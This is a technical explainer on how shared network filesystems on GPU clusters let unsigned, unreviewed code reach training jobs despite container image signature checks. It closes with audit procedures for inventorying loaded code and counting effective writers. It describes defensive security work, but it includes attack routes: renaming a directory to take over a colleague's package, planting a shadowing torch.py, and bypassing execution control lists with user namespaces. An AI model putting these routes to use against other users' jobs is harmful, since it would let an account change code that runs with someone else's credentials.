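# Shared network filesystems as an unsigned code channel on GPU clusters

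## How one shared directory supplies code to many jobs

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that work together on computations too large for any one of them, such as training a language model. Most of the servers are compute nodes, which hold the GPUs. Users rarely work on these directly. They connect to a login node, a smaller machine for editing files and submitting jobs. A job is a request to run a particular program on a given number of GPUs. A scheduler queues jobs and starts each one when enough compute nodes are free. Research clusters commonly use Slurm as the scheduler, while others use Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The login and compute nodes all reach the same storage over the network. In NVIDIA's documented layout for its DGX SuperPOD clusters, the login nodes mount the filesystems so that users can develop code there, and high-speed storage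 serves every node.

A shared filesystem is mounted by many machines at once, and all of them can access the same files. A program saved there from a login node is therefore available on every compute node, so users don't have to copy it to each one. But anyone who can write to a shared directory can also change what other people's jobs run, even on a cluster that checks software signatures before starting a program.

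### The filesystems and their directories

Mounting a filesystem attaches it to a machine's directory tree, so that programs can open its files by ordinary paths, wherever the disks are. The most familiar network filesystem is NFS, the Network File System, which Sun Microsystems created in 1984 to share files between computers on a local network, according to Arch Linux's *nfs(5)*. In its simplest form, one server holds the files, and each client machine sends its reads and writes to that server.

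Lustre keeps file names, permissions and layouts on a metadata server and file contents on object storage servers, according to Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Architecture for Admins*. It can split a file's contents into chunks and distribute them among the object storage servers. A client opening a file asks the metadata server for the layout, then reads the contents directly from the object storage servers. Applications see one ordinary filesystem. Lustre Wiki's *Understanding Lustre Internals* reports that over 60% of the world's 500 fastest computers used Lustre, and that the largest installations had more than 50,000 clients.

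Administrators usually give each user a home directory for personal files and each team a project directory. A project directory and everything below it form a project tree, which belongs to the team. Scratch directories hold large temporary files such as datasets and checkpoints (saved states of a model in training). NVIDIA advises SuperPOD users to keep scripts, code and Dockerfiles (recipes for container images) on the home filesystem. *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*, part of a reference design that NVIDIA (2026) published in April, specifies an NFS share for that filesystem, especially on clusters that run Slurm. NVIDIA's *Storage Requirements* for cloud providers also requires NFS for home directories.

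The division into home, project and scratch directories is a convention. NFS and Lustre store a Python module and a photograph the same way, and a job can import code from scratch as easily as from home.

### Unix permissions in one listing

Who may change a shared file depends first on its Unix permissions, which Lustre follows and which NFS servers generally apply too. Here is a listing of an invented project tree that belongs to a group named vision, with notes on the right:

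```
$ ls -la /projects/vision
drwxrws---   3 root   vision  4096 Nov 30 09:12 .           <- top of the project tree
drwxr-xr-x  31 root   root    4096 Oct  2 14:40 ..          <- /projects, one level up
lrwxrwxrwx   1 bo     vision     8 Nov 12 10:31 latest -> trainlib
-rw-rw----   1 amara  vision  2210 Nov 28 17:05 launch.sh   <- all of vision can edit
-rw-r--r--   1 bo     vision   871 Nov 12 10:31 metrics.py  <- only bo can edit in place
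drwxrws---+  6 amara  vision  4096 Nov 30 09:12 trainlib    <- library that jobs import
```

The first character gives the type: `d` for a directory, `l` for a symbolic link, a hyphen for an ordinary file. The next nine give read, write and execute permission (`r`, `w`, `x`), first for the file's owner, then for other members of the file's group, and then for everyone else. The names of the owner and the group come after the link count. Here `launch.sh` is group-writable, so every member of the vision group can change it, but `metrics.py` is not group-writable.

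Write permission on a file allows a user to change its contents. Write permission on a directory allows a user to create and remove files in it, according to GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits*. Amara cannot edit Bo's `metrics.py`, but Amara belongs to vision, which can write to the directory, and so can delete `metrics.py` and put a new file of the same name in its place. The effective writers of a path, meaning everyone who can change what it delivers to a job, may therefore include users who lack write permission on the file.

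Execute permission also has two meanings. On a directory, it gives access to the files inside. Outsiders have no permissions on the top directory, so they cannot reach `metrics.py` even though its own bits let everyone read it. On a file, execute permission allows running the file as a program. Python modules do not need it because the interpreter only has to read them, so `metrics.py` runs when a job imports it even though it has no `x` bit set.

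The program that creates a file requests its permissions, and the user's umask removes some of them. The umask is written in octal digits, where 4 stands for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. In the usual case in Linux man-pages' *umask(2)*, a program requests 0666, which is read and write for everyone, and the typical umask of 022 removes write permission from the group and others. The result is 0644, or `rw-r--r--`, as on `metrics.py`. With a umask of 007, the result would be `rw-rw----`, as on `launch.sh`.

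The `s` in a directory's group permissions is the setgid bit. New files in the directory take its group instead of their creator's, and new subdirectories also inherit the bit. GNU says the bit is meant to let users share files more easily. Cenaero's *Setgid (Set Group ID)*, a help page for users of a Belgian cluster, recommends it for project directories for this reason. Setgid sets only a file's group, not its permissions, so Bo's umask still kept the group from writing to `metrics.py`.

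Access control lists (ACLs) close that gap by granting rights to particular users or groups beyond the basic three sets of permissions for owner, group and others. `ls` marks files that have an ACL with a plus sign. A directory can also have a default ACL, which, according to Arch Linux's *acl(5)*, supplies the initial ACL of anything created inside. Linux ignores the umask where a default ACL exists.

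On Mahuika, a cluster run by New Zealand's research computing provider NeSI, home directories are private by default, but project directories are shared. According to NeSI's *File Permissions and Groups*, root (the administrator account) owns the top directory of each project, the setgid bit is on, and a default ACL lets every project member read, write and execute. Because the default ACL applies instead of the umask, an ordinary new source file in a project tree is group-writable even if its author has set a cautious umask. NeSI recommends read-only groups for projects with a broad membership, but creates them only on request.

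The sticky bit, by contrast, lets only a file's owner, the directory's owner or a privileged process rename or delete a file in the directory, according to Linux man-pages' *inode(7)*. If the administrator had set it on `/projects/vision`, Amara could not have replaced `metrics.py`. It would not have protected `launch.sh`, because the whole group can edit that file's contents without deleting anything.

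### Images, signatures, mounts and links

Many jobs now start from a container image, a packaged set of files that usually includes an operating system and libraries. The publisher can sign the image with a private key. An image signature check, run before the job starts, confirms that an approved key signed the image, and it fails if anyone has changed a file in the image since it was signed.

Jobs usually also need files from outside the image. They often get them through a bind mount, which makes a host directory, often on shared storage, visible inside the container. A symbolic link is a file that holds the path of another file or directory, and the system follows that path each time a program uses the link. In the listing above, `latest` is 8 bytes because it contains only the eight letters of `trainlib`.

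### One edit

Suppose Amara, on a login node, opens `/projects/vision/trainlib/loss.py`, changes one line and saves. The login node sends the change to the storage server, which accepts it because Amara has write permission for the file. Bo submitted a training job the evening before, and it is still in the queue. When it starts, the cluster verifies that the signature on Bo's container image is valid. The container starts with the project tree bind-mounted inside. When Bo's program imports `trainlib.loss`, the Python interpreter searches its list of directories, finds the file on the shared filesystem, and runs it with Amara's new line.

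Nobody built, reviewed or signed that line. The team may keep `trainlib` in a version control system such as Git and review changes before merging them, but the job reads whatever is in the directory, committed or not. The image signature check worked as designed, but it did not cover `loss.py`, which was never part of the image. The shared directory is an unsigned code channel, which means that code can reach a job through it without any check of a signature on that code.

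The new line also runs with Bo's permissions and not with Amara's. It can read Bo's private home directory if the job can, and it can use any password or access key that Bo's job carries. Every later job that imports the file is in the same position, whoever submitted it. (Jobs already running mostly keep the version they have loaded, though caches and late imports complicate this.)

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two Slurm clusters at Meta, one with 16,000 GPUs and one with 8,000. Users submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller. An NFS service held their home directories and Python environments. The paper does not report how many jobs used the same code, but if one job in a hundred on the larger cluster imported a particular library, an edit to that library would reach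 about 72 jobs in a day.

### Why research teams want live shared code

This arrangement reflects how researchers work, not carelessness by administrators. Researchers change their code all the time and run it themselves. Writing from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing center, Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) said in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that every user of such a system is in effect a software developer, though software is not most users' main field of expertise, and that some of the code is an early prototype. Building and signing a new image after each edit would be a considerable burden for these users.

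The case for a shared directory is stronger for large jobs. Some faults appear only when a job runs on thousands of GPUs. To find one, an engineer may add a line that prints a value, restart the job, check the output and try again. Every machine in the job needs the edited code each time.

Meta has described this use in public. In March 2024 it announced two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, one of which it was using to train its Llama 3 language model. At eight GPUs to a server, each cluster had about 3,000 machines. Meta's own storage system, Tectonic, handled training data and checkpoints. For developers, Meta had worked with the storage vendor Hammerspace on a parallel version of NFS. Meta said this let engineers debug jobs interactively on thousands of GPUs, "as code changes are immediately accessible to all nodes within the environment".

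That announcement is now old, and later statements add little to it. In September 2024, Myklebust (2024) reported in *Advancements in PNFS / NFS v4.2* that a Hammerspace deployment at Meta had 42 petabytes on more than 1,000 storage nodes and fed 24,000 GPUs. Myklebust is Hammerspace's chief technology officer, so these are a vendor's figures. 42 petabytes is far more than source code could fill, so the system probably held much else. In *AI Infra at Meta*, presented at a conference in August 2025, Bland (2025) again described the NFS system as a tool for interactive debugging, but the slide linked to the 2024 announcement and may only repeat it.

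In the most recent account, from July 2026, Meta (2026) wrote that training over an NFS-like interface to Tectonic was still in wide use at the company, but that its modern training stack was slowly moving to object storage, where programs fetch data through a software library. The account covers datasets, model weights and checkpoints but does not mention source code or Hammerspace, so it is unclear whether engineers there still edit live code on NFS.

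None of these statements covers who could write to the shared code at Meta or whether anything checked it before it ran. They are good evidence that a large developer wanted live shared code and put resources into getting it, but they don't show that anyone misused it.

Meta praised the fact that a change in one place reaches every node at once, but an intruder would want the same property. Bug fixes and sabotage both reach the storage server as writes from an account with permission, and the server delivers them equally fast. Trust among colleagues helps only while each account is controlled by its owner. Prout and colleagues recall that intrusions took computing centers in several European countries offline in May 2020, though they do not connect those intrusions with shared code.

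Useful file sharing is hard to give up. Their own laboratory changed the Linux kernel to stop users from sharing files casually, but kept approved project groups as the intended way to share code and data. Within such a group, one member's edit can still become part of another member's job.

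## What a signed image leaves out

An image signature check tests only the image, so stricter settings or better keys would not have kept Amara's unsigned line out of Bo's job.

### From digest to admission

Most container images follow the Open Container Initiative (OCI) format. An OCI image has layers, which hold its files, and a configuration, which holds defaults such as the command to run. A manifest lists these parts with their digests. A digest is a short string that a hash function computes from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same digest. Changing one file in a layer changes the layer's digest, which changes the manifest and so the manifest's own digest. The manifest's digest therefore identifies the whole image.

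The publisher signs a short text that contains this digest. A sample in Sylabs' *Signing and Verifying Containers*, part of the manual for the container program SingularityCE, also gives the signature's type, the program that made it and the time. The sample contains nothing about mounts or the command that a job will run. The publisher usually signs the image long before anyone writes the job.

On Kubernetes, an admission controller can run the check. This is a program that Kubernetes consults before it creates a pod, the group of one or more containers in which a job runs. The controller in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* works roughly like this:

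1. A user submits a pod specification that names an image, either by digest or by a tag such as `pytorch:26.03`. A tag is a label, and the publisher can move it to a different image at any time.
2. The controller looks up the digest behind the tag and puts it into the specification, so that the image cannot change between the check and the start of the job.
3. It selects the policies whose patterns match the image. Each policy lists authorities, which are usually public keys or the identities of approved signers.
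4. It fetches the image's signatures and tests them. Every matching policy needs a valid signature from at least one of its authorities.
5. It admits the pod or refuses it. If no policy matches the image, the default is to refuse.

After that, a compute node downloads the image, mounts the directories that the pod asks for and starts the command. If Bo's cluster ran Kubernetes, the pod might look like this, with notes on the right:

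```
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: bo-train
spec:
  containers:
  - name: train
    image: registry.example.org/vision/pytorch@sha256:9c1e...  <- the check tests this
    workingDir: /projects/vision
    command: ["python", "-m", "trainlib.train"]                <- runs shared code
    volumeMounts:
    - name: projects
      mountPath: /projects
  volumes:
  - name: projects
    nfs:
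      server: storage.example.org
      path: /projects
```

Suppose Bo submits this pod on Monday, Amara edits `loss.py` on Tuesday, and Bo submits the identical pod again on Wednesday. The image's digest, its signatures, the approved keys and the policy are the same on both days, so the controller reaches the same decision, but the two jobs run different code. Extending the policy to the rest of the specification would not distinguish the jobs, because the mount and the command are the same too. The extended policy could only refuse the mount on both days or allow it on both. Detecting the edit requires a check on the shared files themselves.

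A mount can also override code that the publisher signed. When a container program mounts a directory at a path where the image already has files, the mounted files hide the image's own. Apptainer's *Bind Paths and Mounts* mentions this for images that keep files in the home directory, and the same would happen to a Python library under `/opt`. The signed library is still in the image and the signature is still valid, but the job runs the mounted copy.

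Image signature checks are still worth having because they stop a job from starting with an image that someone has swapped in the registry. They also cover the operating system and the large libraries, which make up most of the code by volume, but they provide less protection for the code that a research team edits every day.

### Kubernetes, Apptainer and Borg

Kubernetes' built-in interface for image review leaves out mounts. According to Kubernetes' *Image Policy API (v1alpha1)*, the reviewing program receives the image names, the namespace (a named section of the cluster, often one per team) and certain annotations (notes attached to the pod). The interface has no field for volumes or commands, so the program cannot check them unless someone copies them into an annotation.

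Sigstore's controller can also pass a policy the pod's specification, including its mounts and command, if an administrator sets `includeSpec` on that policy. The setting is off by default. Even when it is on, the specification may contain little information about the storage, because many pods name only a claim, such as `team-data`, and a separate object describes the server and directory behind it.

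Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* describes a similar policy tool, which extracts image references from pods and verifies their signatures. It can also replace tags with digests, and Kyverno's *verify images* lists this as the default for an older type of rule. Both tools have settings that let jobs past the check. Sigstore's controller normally checks only namespaces labeled to opt in, and a policy in `warn` mode admits a failing image with a warning. Kyverno lets administrators write exceptions for teams that need to bypass a policy.

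Slurm clusters often use other container programs, such as Apptainer and SingularityCE. Both descend from Singularity, which was written for shared research clusters, and both offer an Execution Control List to restrict which images may run. The list applies to SIF files, which hold a whole image and its signatures in one file. In Apptainer, each entry gives a directory and the fingerprints of one or more keys. In `whitelist` mode, a SIF file in that directory may run if it was signed with at least one of those keys, while `whitestrict` mode requires signatures from all of them. Neither mode checks mounts, scripts or arguments. The list also ignores other image formats, such as unpacked directories, so an administrator has to block those with separate settings. In the Debian package that includes *syecl.toml.example*, the list is off until an administrator activates it.

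Users can often bypass the list by creating a user namespace, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary user act as administrator inside a confined environment. That is enough to set up a container, so they can run any image with their own copy of Singularity or with standard Linux tools such as `unshare`. Sylabs acknowledges this in *Security in SingularityCE* and tells administrators who rely on the list to disable user namespaces for ordinary users and run SingularityCE in setuid mode. In that mode, a small helper program with root's privileges sets up each container.

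Apptainer gives the same warning and does not install that helper by default, so a default installation cannot enforce the list. Enroot, NVIDIA's container program for GPU clusters, needs user namespaces, so a cluster that offers Enroot cannot disable them and therefore cannot rely on the list either.

User namespaces weaken the signature as well as the list. Without the helper program, SingularityCE either unpacks the image into a directory or mounts it through FUSE, which runs a filesystem as an ordinary user's program. Sylabs says that either way, the contents can easily change while the container runs, and nobody can then verify them against the original signature.

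A cluster that fixed everything on the list would still run Amara's edit, because Apptainer by default lets users choose their own bind mounts, which the list doesn't cover. Sylabs presents this openness as part of the design, citing the principle of "integration over isolation", which is meant to give users easy access to GPUs and network filesystems.

Google's Binary Authorization for Borg goes further because it starts from the source code. Borg schedules jobs on Google's own servers. In a description last updated in May 2024, Google says that an engineer other than the author must approve each change to most of its code. An isolated build system then compiles the code and signs a certificate listing the sources, the dependencies and the digests of the results. Every job runs under a service identity, which gives it access to particular data. Borg's central controller checks each submitted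 job against the policy for its identity and issues the job's credentials only if it complies. The default policy also requires review of configuration changes, including changes to command-line flags and arguments. Another process rechecks each running job at least once a day.

If all of Bo's program came from such a build, Amara could not change `loss.py` without a colleague's approval. But Google's description does not cover directories that a job mounts, so a Borg job might still be able to load code from one. Reviewing the arguments would help somewhat, because a reviewer would see a flag that pointed to a shared directory, but would not see later changes to the files in it.

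The exceptions matter more for GPU clusters. Google lets development jobs run with fewer controls if they cannot reach sensitive data, and engineers can override the check in an emergency if they give a reason. Google also says that iterative development of machine learning code does not lend itself to human review before deployment, and that it uses alternative controls there, which it does not describe. Its system is good evidence that a very large operator can tie production jobs to reviewed code, but much weaker evidence that research clusters can do the same, because most of the work on them resembles the exceptions.

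| | Kubernetes image checks | Execution Control List | Binary Authorization for Borg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Valid signature on the digest | Signing keys and location of the SIF file | Reviewed source and a verifiable build |
| Mounts | Only if a policy reads the pod specification | No | Not mentioned |
| Scripts | Only those inside the image | Only those inside the image | Reviewed if they are part of the build |
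| Job configuration | Only if a policy reads the pod specification | No | Flags, arguments and parameters need review |
| Main ways past the check | Namespaces that have not opted in, warnings instead of refusals, exceptions | User namespaces, other image formats | Jobs without sensitive data, emergencies, approved exceptions |

### Mounts that the job specification omits

Bo's pod at least specifies its mount, but on many Slurm clusters the site's configuration or the container program's defaults cause shared directories to be mounted even when the job doesn't specify them.

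Apptainer 1.5 mounts the user's home directory and the current working directory by default, along with `/tmp` and several system paths. If Bo starts a container from `/projects/vision`, the container has access to the whole project tree. Administrators can add more directories for every container, and one setting, `mount hostfs`, adds every filesystem mounted on the host. Users can add mounts through an environment variable, `APPTAINER_BINDPATH`. Apptainer's documentation suggests setting it in `.bashrc`, which the shell runs at startup, if the same directories are always needed. On most clusters `.bashrc` is on the shared filesystem, so a file on shared storage can determine which other parts of shared storage are mounted in a container.

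GPU clusters that run Slurm often use Enroot with Pyxis, a plugin that adds container options to Slurm's commands. NVIDIA's *Slinky Slurm Enroot Configuration*, for clusters that run Slurm on Kubernetes, sets `ENROOT_MOUNT_HOME=yes` by default, which mounts the user's home directory in every container. The setting is in the cluster-wide file `/etc/enroot/enroot.conf`, so jobs don't have to request the mount. The option list in NVIDIA's *Pyxis* warns that system-level settings may have already mounted the home directory.

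An administrator can change the Slinky default to `no`, but running pods keep the old value until the administrator replaces them. Replacing a worker pod ends the jobs on that node, so NVIDIA recommends draining the cluster first. An administrator should test the change with a new job and not just read the file, which can show `no` while pods still use the old value.

On clusters of this kind, the Slurm workers are long-running pods, and Kubernetes checks a worker's image when it creates the pod. A user's job later starts its own container inside the worker through Enroot. This doesn't create a new pod, so the Kubernetes admission controller checks neither the job's image nor its mounts.

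Two university clusters mount more than the home directory. NEMO2, at the University of Freiburg in Germany, mounts all home directories and all workspaces read-write in every container, according to bwHPC's *NEMO2/Containers/Enroot*. File permissions still apply inside the container, so Bo cannot read a stranger's private files. But Bo can import any code the account can read, including code in other people's directories. Stanford's *Enroot* lists the mounts on its Sherlock cluster: the user's home and scratch directories, those of the user's group, and the Oak storage system for groups that have it.

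These mounts are useful because scripts that refer to home or workspace paths work inside the container without changes, as bwHPC points out. Its example batch script for GPU jobs names a container called `pytorch` and runs `/work/classic/myWs/train.py` directly from a workspace. The script has no mount options, so a checker that searched it for mounts would find nothing to refuse, even though the job's main program is on shared storage. Anyone who judges a job by its specification therefore needs the site's configuration too.

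### The package that came from the home directory

A user of a GPU cluster found this route by accident. In *Potential bug in vllm_&lt;wx&gt;.&lt;yz&gt;-py3 container images*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the user describes running NVIDIA's image for vLLM, a program that serves language models, under Apptainer. The line `import yaml` failed because part of the `yaml` package was missing. The user first hit the error in release 25.10, and the newer release 26.03 failed in the same way, so it looked like a bug in NVIDIA's images.

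The error message showed that the broken package was in `.local/lib/python3.12/site-packages` under the user's home directory, not in the image. Python keeps packages there that a user has installed without administrator rights. Apptainer had mounted the home directory by default, and the image's Python 3.12 used the personal directory for that version. Python searches this directory before the system's packages so that users can install their own versions. The interpreter found the incomplete `yaml` there and stopped searching.

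The user then started the container with `--no-home`, which leaves out the home directory, and the error went away. Both images were intact, so an image signature check could not have caught the fault. The user noticed it only because a file was missing. A complete copy of `yaml` with one altered line would have loaded without any message, and vLLM would have used it.

The accident shows that code from a home directory can take precedence over code from an image without anyone asking for it. It does not show one person changing another's job, since nobody attacked this user and the package was in the user's own directory. However, any program that had ever run under the account could have written to the same directory. A malicious package that the user once tried outside a container could leave a file there, and containers with the same Python version would load it from then on, whether or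 not their images were signed.

The same thing happened in September 2025 to a user converting brain scans with a container for the program heudiconv. In *No home isolation with apptainer can cause Python errors when running heudiconv*, msz (2025) reported following the project's instructions and getting an error from nibabel, a package for reading scans. The process had loaded an old nibabel from the home directory and NumPy, a numerical library, from the image. The old nibabel used a feature that NumPy had removed in version 2.0. Setting `APPTAINER_NO_HOME=1` solved the problem.

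The mixture depends on details that users rarely think about, such as the image's Python version. The heudiconv image loaded the old nibabel because the image had Python 3.9 and the package was in the home directory's folder for 3.9. An image with Python 3.11 would have ignored it. So a job can run correctly for months and then pick up different code after a routine image upgrade.

Turning off the home mount is not enough if the job starts from a directory inside the home directory, because Apptainer still mounts that working directory unless the user disables both mounts with `--no-mount home,cwd`. The `--containall` option replaces the real home with an empty temporary directory. Setting `PYTHONNOUSERSITE=1` stops Python from searching the personal package directory even when the home directory is present. None of these settings keeps out a project tree that the user or the site has mounted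 on purpose.

### Making an inventory of shared code

To close the channel, an administrator first needs a list of the code that jobs load from shared storage. Documentation is a poor source for this list because the mounts may come from any of several configuration files. A better method is to submit a short version of a typical job with the same options and examine it from the inside.

1. Start with the mounts. Inside the job's container, the following command lists those that come from NFS or Lustre:

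   ```
   grep -E ' - (nfs|nfs4|lustre) ' /proc/self/mountinfo
   ```

Each line includes the path inside the container and, after the hyphen, the filesystem type and the server. On clusters with other shared filesystems, such as GPFS or BeeGFS, the pattern must include those names too.

2. Read the job script. Slurm copies a batch script when the user submits it, and `scontrol write batch_script` followed by the job's number retrieves the copy. The copy does not include other scripts that it calls. If Bo's batch script runs `/projects/vision/launch.sh`, then `launch.sh` goes on the list, as does every script that `launch.sh` calls.

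3. Check the shell startup files, such as `.bashrc` and `.bash_profile`. Slurm normally passes the submitting shell's environment to the job. Pyxis then passes exported variables into the container, although values that the image has already set take precedence. A `PYTHONPATH` from `.bashrc` can therefore redirect imports inside a container whose image does not set that variable. Running `env` in the container shows what arrived. `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` and `LD_PRELOAD` deserve the same attention because they decide which compiled libraries a program loads.

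4. List the environment modules. Many clusters provide software through commands such as `module load cuda`, which change the search paths for programs and libraries. Each module file is a small script, and teams often keep their own on project storage. `module show` prints the location of a module file and the changes it makes.

5. Examine conda and virtual environments. These are directories that hold installed Python packages and often an interpreter, and users usually keep them in home or project directories, as on Meta's research clusters. `python -m site` prints the directories that Python searches, in order. Some files in them run without any import in the job's own program. According to Debian's *site.rst*, a copy of Python's manual, the interpreter tries to import a module named `sitecustomize` every time it starts, and that module can do anything. Files ending in `.pth` add directories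 to the search path, and in many Python versions they can also run code. A newer copy of the manual in the source code of Chromium describes `.start` files, which run code before the program's first line.

6. Look for editable installs. A developer who installs a package with `pip install -e` does not copy its code into the environment. The environment receives a pointer to the source directory, so that edits take effect the next time a program starts. `pip list --editable` finds these packages. An image can contain such a pointer too. If its builder made an editable install from `/workspace` and jobs later mount a project tree at `/workspace`, the signed image will import whatever is in the project tree.

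7. Go through the project repository. Besides the modules that the program imports, it may hold configuration files that name the Python classes to load, so that changing one word selects different code. Checkpoints and datasets also belong on the list if they use pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a program opens the file.

8. Include compiled files. Python saves a compiled version of each imported module, called bytecode, in a directory named `__pycache__`. By default it reuses the bytecode if the size and modification time recorded there match the source file. Someone who can write to `__pycache__` can therefore change what runs and leave the source file as it was. Git will not usually report the change, because most projects tell it to ignore bytecode. Compiled libraries and cached GPU programs have the same problem, and Triton, a widely used compiler for GPU code,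 keeps its cache in the home directory by default.

9. Find the image files themselves. Pyxis accepts the path of an image file on shared storage as well as the name of an image in a registry. Stanford advises users to keep such files in their own scratch directory or their group's, and Pyxis on Sherlock caches downloaded images on scratch too. Enroot also unpacks images into ordinary directories. On NEMO2 these are in the home directory by default, and bwHPC shows users how to move them to a workspace with a symbolic link.

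bwHPC recommends starting an unpacked container with write access and installing extra packages in it before submitting batch jobs. When a later job specifies that container by name, Pyxis uses the existing directory and skips the import. Even if the publisher signed the original image and the site verified it on the first download, the modified directory no longer matches the signed digest.

The finished list can then be compared with what the program really loads. For Python, a few lines at the end of the short test job are enough:

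```
import os, sys
shared = ("/home/", "/projects/", "/scratch/")   # mounts found in step 1
for name, module in sorted(sys.modules.items()):
    path = getattr(module, "__file__", None)
    if path and os.path.realpath(path).startswith(shared):
        print(name, os.path.realpath(path))
```

This prints every imported module whose file is in one of the shared directories, after following symbolic links. In Bo's job it would print `trainlib.loss` and its path. In the vLLM container, with a complete `yaml` in the home directory, it would have revealed the substitution, which produced no error message.

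The script covers one Python process at one moment, so it misses modules imported later, shell scripts, compiled libraries loaded by other libraries, and other processes that the job starts. `strace -f -e trace=openat,execve` catches these by recording the files that a program and its child processes open or run. It slows the program down a lot and also records every data file, so it suits a test of a few minutes on one node. Training, evaluation and data preparation often load different code, so each needs its own run.

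## Working out who can change the code

Each path in an inventory of shared code has its own set of effective writers. A file's permissions are a poor guide to how many there are, because a program reaches the file through a chain of directories, and a change to any of them can change what the program finds.

*Where Do You Want to Go Today?* (Chari, Halevi and Venema, 2010) defines the manipulators of a path as the users who own, or can write to, any directory that the system visits while looking up the path. The paper aimed to stop privileged programs, such as mail servers, from opening the wrong file, so its definition leaves out users who can only edit the file's contents. *How to Open a File and Not Get Hacked* (Kupsch and Miller, 2008) includes them. It calls a path trusted if only trusted users can alter the route to the file or the file's contents. Effective writers are therefore the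 people a job has to trust when it loads the path.

### A procedure for one path

Kupsch and Miller's test checks a path from the root directory down and stops at the first entry that an untrusted user could change, because a program only needs a yes-or-no answer. An audit must check every entry in the path to identify everyone who can change the code.

1. List the directories. The command `namei -l`, followed by the path, prints the permissions, owner and group of every component from `/` down to the file. If one of them is a symbolic link, the directories on the way to its target count too.

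2. At the file itself, count everyone whom the permission bits allow to write.

3. At each directory, count everyone with both write and execute permission. They can replace its entries, as Amara could replace `metrics.py`.

4. Count the owner of the file and of each directory, even where the bits are read-only, because an owner can restore write permission with `chmod`. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, root owns the home directories for this reason, as Prout and colleagues explain, so users cannot open up the top level of their own homes.

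5. Run `getfacl` on the same components and count the users and groups that an ACL allows to write. `namei` does not show ACLs.

6. Leave out anyone who cannot reach the entry because a directory above it is closed to them. A file that everyone may write, inside a closed project directory, is open only to the members of that project. Check first that no other mount exposes the inner directory by a shorter route.

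7. Replace each group with the accounts in it. `getent group vision` prints the listed members but usually omits accounts that have vision as their primary group, so it is safer to run `id -nG` on every account and look for the group in the output.

8. Add the administrators. Root on a storage server can change any file, and whoever approves new members of a group can give someone write access without touching a file. Whether root on a compute node counts, or a user who impersonates a writer, depends on how the server identifies users.

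Step 3 has an exception for directories with the sticky bit set. People who own neither the directory nor the file cannot replace an existing file there, so they are not included in the count.

They can still create new entries, which is often enough to change what a Python import loads. If a directory holds both `metrics.py` and a subdirectory `metrics` with an `__init__.py`, `import metrics` loads the subdirectory. Amara could create that subdirectory in a sticky directory and supply the code that Bo's jobs import as `metrics`, without touching Bo's `metrics.py`.

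Researchers distrust sticky directories for other reasons. Chari and colleagues count everyone who can write to `/tmp` as a manipulator of the paths below it, even though `/tmp` is normally sticky, because a user may be able to move someone else's files into it. Kupsch and Miller never trust an ordinary file in a sticky directory. On the systems they describe, any user could create a hard link, which is a second name for an existing file, to someone else's file. A colleague could give one of Bo's old scripts a name that a job is going to load, and a listing would show Bo as its owner. The Linux setting `fs.protected_hardlinks` now blocks most such links, but it has to be on for every machine that mounts the storage.

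An audit should therefore apply the sticky exception only to files that jobs open by exact name, such as an existing batch script. If Python searches a directory, the audit should count everyone who can write to that directory as able to change the code.

### A file with one apparent writer

Suppose that the vision group has 160 members. Bo has added a package called `augment` to the project tree and assigned it to `vis-core`, a group of 14 people who all belong to vision as well. Bo is one of the 14 and Amara is not. Here is the path to one of its modules, with notes on the right:

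```
$ namei -l /projects/vision/augment/crop.py
f: /projects/vision/augment/crop.py
drwxr-xr-x root root     /
drwxr-xr-x root root     projects
drwxrws--- root vision   vision      <- 160 people can write here
drwxrwsr-x bo   vis-core augment     <- 14 people can write here
-rw-r--r-- bo   vis-core crop.py     <- only Bo can edit in place
```

Someone who ran `ls -l` on `crop.py` would see the last line and conclude that the file had one writer. The procedure gives a different answer:

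| Route | Who can use it | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `crop.py` | Bo | 1 |
| Replace `crop.py` inside `augment` | The 14 members of `vis-core`, including Bo | 14 |
| Replace `augment` inside `/projects/vision` | The 160 members of vision, including those 14 | 160 |
| Change anything as root | 4 administrators | 164 |

Amara has no write permission on `augment` or on anything in it. She cannot delete the directory either, because she would have to empty it first. But renaming a directory within the same parent needs write permission only on the parent, which she has:

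```
cd /projects/vision
mv augment augment.old
cp -r augment.old augment
```

Amara owns the new `augment` and all the files in it, so she can change `crop.py`, and the next job that imports it gets her version. A colleague who looked at the listing would notice that the owner had changed from bo to amara, but Python does not check a module's owner before importing it.

The count would stay at 160 plus the administrators if Bo made `crop.py` read-only or removed the group's write permission on `augment`. Removing that permission on `/projects/vision` would reduce the 160 to 14, and also removing it on `augment` would leave only Bo of those 14. But without write permission on `/projects/vision`, the other members could no longer create anything at the top of their own project tree.

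A sticky bit on `/projects/vision` would also reduce the writers of this path to 14, because root owns the directory and Bo owns `augment`. But it would give the job as a whole less protection, because any of the 160 could still create a file named `torch.py` in `/projects/vision`. Bo's job starts with `python -m` from that directory, so Python searches it before the packages in the image and would import that file instead of the signed copy of PyTorch.

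### A job that uses four trees

Most jobs load code from several places, and a job's effective writers are the union of the writers of everything it loads. Suppose that Bo's job uses the project tree, a Python environment that several teams maintain together, some data-loading scripts from a speech team, and the cluster's module files. Each group has its own members, but some people belong to more than one:

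| Tree | Writers | Already counted | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/projects/vision` | 160 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| `/projects/ml-env` | 40 | 22 | 18 | 178 |
| `/scratch/speech` | 90 | 35 | 55 | 233 |
| `/apps/modules` | 9 | 2 | 7 | 240 |

The Writers column adds up to 299, but 59 of those are repeats, so 240 different accounts can change what the job runs. (The four administrators are among the nine module maintainers.) An auditor who knows only the group sizes can still tell that the total is between 160, the largest group, and 299, the sum.

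The exact figure takes a list of accounts for each tree. With every account name on the cluster in `accounts.txt`, this produces the list for vision:

```
while read -r user; do
  id -nG "$user" | tr ' ' '\n' | grep -qx vision && echo "$user"
done < accounts.txt > vision.txt
```

After you repeat this step for the other groups and add any owners and ACL entries by hand, `sort -u vision.txt ml-env.txt speech.txt modules.txt | wc -l` prints the number of distinct entries in the four files.

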